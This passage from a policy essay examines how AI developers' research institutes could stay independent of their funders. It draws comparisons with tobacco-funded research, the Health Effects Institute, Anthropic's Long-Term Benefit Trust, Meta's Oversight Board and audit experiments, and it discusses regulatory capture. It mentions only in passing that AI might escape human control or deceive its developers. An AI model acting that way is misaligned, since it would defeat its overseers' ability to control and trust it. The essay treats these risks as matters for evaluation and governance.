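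The Council for Tobacco Research looked respectable because distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board and its grants went to universities. In 1986 it said it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) accepts that a considerable amount of this was good science. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. The Council supported basic research on cancer and looked for other causes of lung disease, including keeping birds as pets. The grants were also useful in court, where jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the Council had supported.

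In a 1999 lawsuit, the federal government alleged that the companies had also agreed to limit biological research in their own laboratories because they did not want to create evidence of harm. The companies denied that they had intended to defraud anyone and argued that their doubts in the 1960s had been reasonable. They also said they had since reformed, citing the end of the Council, which a 1998 settlement with the states had dissolved.

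Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against most of the tobacco companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). She found that for 50 years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the effects of smoking and had suppressed research, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She especially criticized the lawyers for playing "an absolutely central role" in the fraud, CNN Money (2006) reported. Her ruling also barred the companies from recreating the Council or similar bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

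Peer review and a board of eminent scientists did not protect the public in this case, because the distortion came from what the Council refused to fund. Outsiders could read its 2,600 papers, but they learned about the rejected proposals only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. An AI institute could distinguish itself from the Council by publishing a list of the studies its researchers proposed and its managers turned down.

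### Industry ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla named their paper after the Whitecoat Project, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists willing to testify against rules on secondhand smoke. They examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics, 19 had received such funding. Counting past jobs, internships and funding for doctoral study raised the 19 to 32.

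These figures are old, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers could not establish the funding of 118 other professors, and a summer internship ten years ago is a weak tie. Professors who wrote about ethics were only slightly more likely to have company funding than their colleagues, at 58% against 52%. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that companies were trying to influence academics, because they had no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits.

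More recent counts cover larger samples but mostly record where authors work. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that about 28% of papers on language processing had at least one author from industry. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, of which 383 came from the companies. The sample leaves out every other institution, so it does not show industry's share of the whole field. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, and industry-funded papers increasingly cite each other.

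The most careful count of grants and other industry ties comes from a neighbouring subject, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. One in five revealed a tie to industry somewhere in the text, but public records showed that about half had a tie recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

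Journal editors were more likely than authors to have industry ties, at 34% against 21%. The researchers estimate that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less reliable than the others because journals rarely name reviewers, so it relies on the 82 who agreed to be named. It also counts having written a paper with a company employee as a tie. On the other hand, public records included only 14% of the years of company funding that the researchers found on editors' CVs.

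This study also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the theory that companies steer attention towards users. But the study could not show whether company money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to people who already had those interests, and it did not test whether papers with industry ties reached different findings.

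No study has yet measured how company funding affects the findings of AI safety research. Existing counts show only how many researchers are exposed to company money. Measuring the effect would be harder than in medicine, because safety papers rarely test the same thing in the same way. Researchers could start with cases in which a developer and an outside group assessed the same model for the same danger, and check which judged it safer. There are few such cases so far, and the outside group often depends on the developer for its evidence.

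Better disclosure would at least make the sorting possible. In July 2026, O'Connor and Callender published an open letter, in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, asking philosophy journals to require authors to declare relevant industry ties. More than 150 people signed it within days, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a reply by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI. The philosopher supports disclosure but argues that academics have a conflict of their own, because journals prefer papers that criticise AI, funders want ethical problems to solve, and chatbots threaten professors' status and make their teaching harder.

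Any future measurement of a funding effect would compare company researchers with academics. If the academics exaggerate AI's faults, the comparison would make company researchers look more biased than they are. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out, since a legislator who hears from both groups may still have no accurate account of the evidence.

### Alarming findings

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the cigarette companies spent decades denying that their product caused disease, while AI developers regularly publish warnings about theirs. The Anthropic Institute, for example, has written that AI research could escape human control and that fast growth could hurt knowledge workers. An institute run on the Council's model would instead have funded studies of other threats to employment.

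These warnings are good evidence against a policy of denial, but weaker evidence against a funding effect, because danger and commercial value go together in AI, unlike in tobacco. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous because it is good at programming, which is what many customers pay for, whereas the cancer risk of a cigarette does not help to sell it. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* suggests, only as a possibility, that companies fund research on AI as a threat to human survival partly because it makes the technology seem "world-historically powerful". A company that was sincerely worried would also have reason to fund this research.

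It would be more revealing if a company published findings that made its product look worse without making it look more powerful, such as that it gives unreliable medical advice or that people become dependent on it. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and errors that could expose a company to lawsuits. But the figure for universities was 6%, so most of the neglect cannot be due to company money. The sample also excludes system cards, where companies report some of these problems, and ends in March 2025. The clearest difference was in research on bias and ethics, which by then only the academics were studying.

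Companies can also publish alarming findings that put the blame on someone else. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic has documented people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. They argue that companies concentrate on such malicious users in their disclosures and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. Social media companies' interest in why people share false news similarly puts the focus on users. Still, the criminals were real, and publishing their methods helps other companies stop them.

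Another way to judge the warnings is by what companies spend on acting on them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated safety staffing and concluded that it looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models. Headcounts are a crude measure, because engineers without "safety" in their job titles may do some of the work, but they suggest that publishing a warning costs a company much less than acting on it.

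Industrial selection could produce alarming research even if no company intends to use alarm as marketing. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to want a job at a company that is building it, and such a company is more likely to hire them. These researchers may then sincerely overestimate both what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A reader therefore cannot correct for company funding just by assuming that the risks are worse than the company admits.

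When assessing company-funded research, it helps to consider how the opposite result would have affected the company. The Anthropic Institute's finding that Claude wrote most of the company's code was also the better result for sales, so publishing it took little independence, even if it is right. Publishing evidence that Claude weakens its users' thinking would harm Anthropic much more, and would be much better evidence that the company's money had not shaped the research.

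## Arrangements that separate an institute from its funder

A company can make its research more credible by giving up some of its power over the researchers. It can share the cost with a government, hand some decisions to trustees, commit money that it cannot take back, or let someone else choose who receives its funding. Each arrangement protects some of the six components of independence and leaves the company in control of others.

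### Joint public and industry funding

In the 1970s the EPA and American carmakers argued for years about the health effects of exhaust fumes. Both sides were frustrated that the arguing solved nothing, according to an interview with the Health Effects Institute in India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*. So in 1980 the heads of the EPA and the car companies founded the institute to do research that both sides would accept. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal, whom neither side could easily accuse of giving in to pressure.

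Many companies contribute to the industry's half of the institute's core budget. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 car and engine makers among the funders, and the EPA later counted 28. The EPA granted the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, about $5 million a year.

The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute influence it mainly through its board, whose members both the EPA's administrator and the main industry funders must accept. According to the institute's slides, the board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition. A separate Review Committee examines the results, and the institute publishes all of them with that committee's commentary. These rules protect the institute's choice of questions and its right to publish. The institute also avoids recommending policies, which makes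 it easier for both sponsors to keep funding it after a result they dislike.

The Health Effects Institute's best-known test was the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study when it proposed the first American limits on fine particles, which would be expensive for industry. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

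The institute chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original records, repeated the calculations and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as Harvard's, and most of the other models also supported the link. Carmakers had helped to pay for a report that strengthened the case for limits much of industry had fought. But the limits also threatened power stations and oil companies, so the report tested the carmakers' tolerance less than a finding about cars alone would have.

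This arrangement would be harder to apply to AI. Krewski's team did not need the carmakers' permission to see the evidence, since it came from air monitors, death records and Harvard's own files. Researchers at a jointly funded AI institute would have to ask developers for evidence, unless the founding agreement or a law gave them access. The EPA also adopted its limits in 1997 without waiting for the reanalysis, which took about three years. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. The public half of the money is not completely secure either, since a new government can lose interest, as happened with the American AI Safety Institute.

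### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust into its investment documents in 2021 and created the present version in 2023. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic explained in 2023 that its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore made the trust a stockholder with votes and no financial interest.

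#### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, in consultation with the company. Anthropic says they are paid only for their time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trustees serve one-year terms, renewable indefinitely, and must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* She cannot veto a new trustee, but she can object before the appointment.

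The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. The others included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on the technical problem of controlling AI. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the members in October 2026 as Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since Cuéllar left in August for his job at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be a weakness when trustees judge whether a model is dangerous, but it matters less when they decide whether managers have treated a researcher fairly.

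#### What the trust can do

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It has held this right since February 2026, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous critic, found in early October that one of those seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so for more than four months the trust lacked the board majority it had the right to elect.

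Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees block decisions through the directors they appoint, who can vote a proposal down. But those directors have to consider the whole company, including its shareholders, and can disagree with the trustees.

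#### How its terms can change

Anthropic expected to make most changes to the trust with the trustees' agreement. But it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic said it included these provisions because the trust is an experiment, and people rarely design something like this correctly at the first attempt.

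Critics saw stockholders' apparent power to overrule or abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as its main weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, given this power, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but found that investors held the same power. Critics also complained about secrecy. In October, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that seemed to bind the trust was public, so the trustees might have promised to appoint directors in certain ways.

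According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' special share decides general shareholder votes, while a new class of stock lets other employees vote only on certain matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, and that the trust will largely run the company once enough founders have left.

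If he is right, the trust can protect the Anthropic Institute better from outside investors than from the founders. Amazon and Google own large stakes, but their shares generally carry no votes, so they could not easily punish trustees who defended an embarrassing report. The founders could punish them if they persuaded the employees, but that might be hard because many employees joined Anthropic for its stated mission and would not like to see the company overrule its own trustees.

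Anthropic defends the trust by saying it is for extreme events. The company does not expect it to interfere in ordinary business, where it thinks profit and public benefit usually coincide. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Cornell professor Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The trust has not yet faced such a test in public. Its appointments show that it can choose directors, but not what those directors would do if safety and revenue conflicted.

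#### What it can do for the Institute

If managers refused to release a report from the Anthropic Institute, the trustees could advise the chief executive to publish it. That might be enough, since few executives would want to quarrel with a trustee like Ben Bernanke. The trustees could also raise the matter with the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors chosen by the trust. If this failed, the trustees could replace directors, but that would be a drastic response to one delayed paper, and a manager could reasonably expect them never to do it.

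Giving the trustees a small, specific power would be more useful, such as the right to receive every report at the same time as management. They would then at least know which reports management withheld. Anthropic said when Bernanke was appointed that he would advise on its economic research, so he may notice if managers withhold a study of job losses. But a trustee who helped shape a study is less suited to judging a later dispute about it, so another trustee should decide those cases.

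### An irrevocable trust for a separate body

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave up control of some decisions and some money. In 2019 it created a trust to pay for the Oversight Board, a group of academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians who review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta put in $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Meta chose the first trustees and the board's first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling.

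If Meta's Oversight Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on Meta's wider policies are advisory. Meta must respond to them publicly, usually within 60 days, but can reject them.

The board used both powers in its most famous case. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that the suspension could not be open-ended and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook changed the suspension to two years. The case also showed that the board depended on the company for evidence. Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether its design had amplified Trump's posts. Later that year the board complained that Facebook had not been fully open with it about a programme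 that gave prominent users special treatment.

A promise of money and secure jobs therefore does not bring access to evidence or influence over large decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to stop this, and in April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. At the end of 2025, after five years and some job cuts, the board was still deciding cases. It had made more than 300 recommendations and counted about three quarters as carried out or in progress. This is a respectable record, although a company can most easily accept recommendations that require little change.

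The money also runs out eventually. Meta cannot reclaim what it has paid, but it decides whether to pay again, so the board's members have a reason to keep the company reasonably satisfied as the balance falls. An AI company could reduce this pressure by giving a separate institute an endowment large enough to cover its spending from the returns. At a 4% yearly return, an institute that spent $20 million a year would need about $500 million.

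Restoring a single post costs Meta almost nothing, which probably explains why it agreed to binding rulings on individual posts. Giving an AI institute the right to publish would also cost its parent company little for most reports. But a report that a flagship model was unsafe could cost the company billions, and it would have to grant the right before it knew whether such a report was coming.

### Pooled and assigned funding

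In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. They provided more than $10 million for outside research, including better ways to test models for dangerous abilities. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants with advice from outside experts. A researcher with such a grant doesn't depend on any single company, which makes it safer to publish a result that embarrasses one of them.

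The Meridian Institute, the intermediary that had kept the fund's money at a distance from the developers, closed in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, then took over the fund. The separation ended without the companies needing to interfere with a grant. Ten million dollars is also a very small sum for this industry, and researchers still depend on the donors as a group because the donors can decline to refill the fund.

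#### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic hired Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluators still have no standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

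Anthropic has acknowledged that it should not be the one paying its evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding but will pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet. This candour is welcome, and waiting for either would have left Anthropic with less outside scrutiny.

Accenture's sales of services built on Claude may be a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole billion, the payments would average about 0.3% of its revenue. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could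 therefore hurt its own sales. The arrangement fails the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, and pooled funding would not fix that.

#### Taking away the choice of evaluator

Under assigned funding, companies pay into a common fund and a third party decides which evaluator examines which company. An evaluator then has no reason to please a developer in the hope of more work. Pooling the money helps much less if the developer still chooses who receives it.

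The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

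The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than checking a judgment about whether an AI model might deceive its developers. So few people are qualified to evaluate AI that a random draw might send a biology specialist to examine cyber risks. A fund could avoid this by drawing from a short list of specialists in each subject.

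Anthropic could start without its competitors by paying the money it has set aside for evaluation into a fund whose managers choose the evaluators, and inviting other developers to join. The fund would still depend on one donor at first, but Anthropic would no longer choose its own evaluators. Anthropic might fairly object that outsiders would then decide who could read its most valuable secrets. Letting it reject a limited number of evaluators, each for a stated security reason, would address most of this concern.

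### A design for an in-house institute

A company that wants to keep its institute in-house could combine parts of these arrangements. The terms in the table would suit a unit like the Anthropic Institute, though a company without a trust like Anthropic's would need to create one.

| Term | What the company would promise | Component it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Five years of salaries and computing power, with a minimum for each quarter | Money and access to evidence |
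| Publication | A written right to publish 30 days after submitting a report, with removals only on listed security grounds | Publication |
| Dismissal | Only the trustees can dismiss or reassign senior researchers or close the institute | Security of existence |
| Public log | A list of the studies that researchers proposed, with what happened to each | Choice of questions and publication |

A company could write the right to publish into the researchers' employment contracts, and its board could adopt the other terms in a resolution that it could change only with the trustees' consent. At Anthropic, this would give the trustees a small role in management that the company has so far denied them.

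*The budget.* Salaries would be a small expense for Anthropic. At the earlier rough estimate of $10 million a year, they would cost $50 million over five years, while the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share offering, according to Zinner. Computing power would be harder to set aside. A company short of it may have to turn away customers or delay urgent safety work, and managers would resent reserved capacity sitting idle while the institute planned its next study. The institute could lend unused capacity to other teams and take it back at a week's notice. The company could also keep the right to cut the institute's budget in a crisis, but by no more than it cut its research as a whole.

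*The right to publish.* Thirty days is enough for the company to review most reports, but it could reasonably ask for longer to repair a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The rule could allow one 60-day extension, with the trustees deciding any dispute. If the company did not reply in time, the researchers could publish.

The company's better objection is about trade secrets, which were Anthropic's reason for removing much of METR's evidence. The company would probably reject a design that forbade all such removals. The design could instead let it remove technical details that would help a competitor build a stronger model, provided that the report disclosed the removal and kept its conclusion. A listed company would also need an exception allowing it to delay publication when securities law restricts what it can say. The trustees should see the full report during any delay.

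*Dismissal by trustees.* If a researcher leaks a model or harasses a colleague, the company should be able to suspend them and cut off their access the same day, without waiting for the trustees. The trustees could then have 30 days to decide whether to dismiss them. The company might also worry about keeping people who have stopped doing good work. Five-year contracts would limit this problem, though a researcher whose contract is about to end has some reason to be careful about criticizing the company.

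The company should agree not to hire trustees for two years after they leave the trust, because a trustee who hopes for a job at the company is a poor judge of a dispute with its managers. This rule would have prevented Cuéllar from moving straight to his new post. It would probably put off some good candidates, but a trust needs only five people. The dismissal rule would also make little difference when the head of the institute is a founder, as Clark is. He hardly needs the protection, and the trustees are unlikely to dismiss him because the founders can help to overrule them.

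A public log of the institute's studies should include proposals that managers refused. A study's title can reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unreleased model, so the log could list sensitive studies only by number and broad subject until disclosure is safe, while the trustees keep the full version. Researchers also abandon many studies for ordinary reasons, such as bad data, and the company could fairly expect journalists to treat each one as a cover-up. A short reason beside each entry, signed by both the researcher and the manager, would help.

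Publishing a log of withheld studies would not remove the company's fear of looking worse than its competitors. A developer that admitted to withholding five studies could attract more criticism than one that had withheld fifty and kept no log. The company could reasonably ask other developers to publish the same kind of log, and could begin by giving the trustees a confidential one while it waited for the developers to answer.

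## How an institute's work reaches legislation

An institute's research affects the law only if someone who writes laws uses it. That person is often a legislative aide with several other subjects to cover and a few days to prepare. An institute can reach the aide through its choice of subject, its data, its staff's advice, the scholars it funds, or people who have moved between companies and government.

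### The routes

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which of these routes matter most. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and researchers at American, British and European think tanks. They did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

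| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research by funding scholars or working with them | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
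| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |

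Other channels, including the movement of staff between companies and government, each came up in six interviews or fewer. The sample was small and not random, and the experts gave their judgment of what mattered without measuring its effect. The interviews are also dated, since they took place before California and New York passed their laws on frontier AI and two years before Anthropic set up its institute.

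Agenda-setting often happens before there is a bill. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this early stage may be the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. An institute can set the agenda without recommending anything. If it publishes a striking study of AI hacking, hearings may concentrate on hacking and postpone an equally serious problem that nobody has measured. The former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which has all the statistics. Even accurate data can therefore shift a debate toward technical questions that the company knows more about than anyone else.

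A company with exclusive data can also decide how much of it to release. Experts complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies picked out examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary. Funding scholars influences policy more slowly. The former staffer described industrial selection, in which companies back people who already agree with them.

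People also carry ideas between jobs. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Companies can also pay for people to work inside government. In 2023 Politico reported that companies such as Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staffers working on AI. Such staffers may improve a badly drafted bill, but the former staffer thought that extra technical expertise also sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation.

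### Help for people who already agree

Lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that this doesn't fit the common view of lobbying as a way to change legislators' votes, whether through donations or persuasion. The donations also seem too small to buy votes. According to one study they discuss, farm groups bought votes on a 1985 bill by raising their donations by only $180. Groups with no money to donate still get plenty of meetings.

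Hall and Deardorff's own explanation starts from legislators' limited time. Passing a law requires drafting, negotiating and finding allies, and every office has more goals than its staff can pursue. Lobbyists give friendly legislators information, political intelligence and labour, which helps them do more of what they already wanted to do. In economists' terms, this help shifts the legislator's budget line (what the office can achieve with its limited time) without changing their preferences. Hall and Deardorff call the help a matching grant because it achieves little unless the legislator also puts in effort.

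Suppose a senator wants a reporting rule for AI developers and more money for rural hospitals, and her staff have 200 hours to spare. The AI bill would take 300 hours, mostly to learn how developers test their models, so her staff work on hospital funding. If a developer's institute has already published the evidence and its researchers answer questions, the AI bill might take only 80 hours. The senator then introduces it, though her views haven't changed, and her staff have 120 hours left for hospital funding instead of 200.

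Unlike a lobbyist's private help to a senator, an institute's published research is also available to the senator's opponents. But it still makes some bills easier to write. A bill about a harm the institute has measured takes less time to write than one about a harm nobody has measured, even if the unmeasured harm is worse. To detect this influence, researchers would have to look at which bills legislators had time to write, because comparing votes before and after a briefing would not show it.

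Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators mainly lack the capacity to use information, not the information itself. On frontier AI, legislators often lack both. A developer's data can therefore persuade some legislators and save work for others.

### What counts as capture

Critics often call this kind of influence regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them, for example by keeping out competitors. He later wrote that researchers should deduce a law's true purpose from who gained and who lost by it.

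Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture almost everywhere. Nearly every rule benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. A factory safety rule may help large firms, which can afford to comply, and still exist because the public wanted safer factories. They find a similar weakness in a famous letter from 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney expected the commission that enforced the law to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Olney was only predicting what the commission would do.

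Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly, as an industry consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. To establish capture, a researcher must define the public interest in terms that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended this, and that the industry's actions explain an appreciable part of the change. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may miss some real cases.

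They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the rule does less good than it should but is still better than nothing. For example, a testing law that a developer quietly weakened might still be worth keeping.

The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed. That works for judging an agency that ignores its statute, but not an institute whose research influences the statute itself. Someone who accuses such an institute of capture has to defend another standard, such as fewer deaths or lower prices.

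A developer could influence the same rule through consultation, persuasion or capture. If a committee asks how long it takes to test a model for dangerous biological abilities and the developer answers truthfully, that is consultation. If the developer publishes evidence that a proposed deadline is too short, and legislators who can check that evidence extend the deadline, that is persuasion. But if the developer repeatedly hides records showing that the tests take a week, to win delays that leave the public in more danger, its conduct meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

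Wei and colleagues used a looser definition that did not explicitly require intent, but most of their experts still did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The experts' main worry was that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one economist thought that regulatory barriers mattered little compared with training runs that cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It adds that other groups whose interests AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, could also try to sway a regulator.

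### Studies since 2024

A larger and more recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to American federal agencies. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. This finding runs against one theory of regulatory capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical evidence.

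About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations cited their own work about as often. Over half of all these self-citations came from 38 commenters, including businesses, civil society groups and universities. The groups did not differ reliably in the share of their cited research that was preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). But when companies cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs.

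These results are reassuring about public comments, which anyone can read and answer. They do not cover legislatures or private meetings, where a company may have more influence. A company whose expertise officials already trust may also feel less need to cite anything.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reached a more alarming conclusion. It found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. However, fitting a pattern falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, and journalists are more likely to write about aggressive lobbying than about routine advice.

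### "When AI builds itself"

The Anthropic Institute's most prominent report does not fit that common pattern, because it argued that the world might need to slow AI down. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026. Besides Claude's share of the company's code, they released several kinds of internal data:

- The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.
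- In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI.
- In a test of making a small AI training program run faster, Claude went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one.
- At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

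Favaro and Clark qualified the eightfold increase because it counted lines of code, and they thought the true benefit was probably lower than reported in the poll. They had chosen the 129 moments because the researcher had gone wrong. In a footnote, they reported that at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Their policy proposal was also conditional. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected that Anthropic would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would achieve much less, in their view, because others could take the lead. They acknowledged that verification would be hard, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The Institute promised to study how to verify a pause or slowdown, discuss the issue with policymakers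 and others, and publish the outcome of those discussions.

#### How others received it

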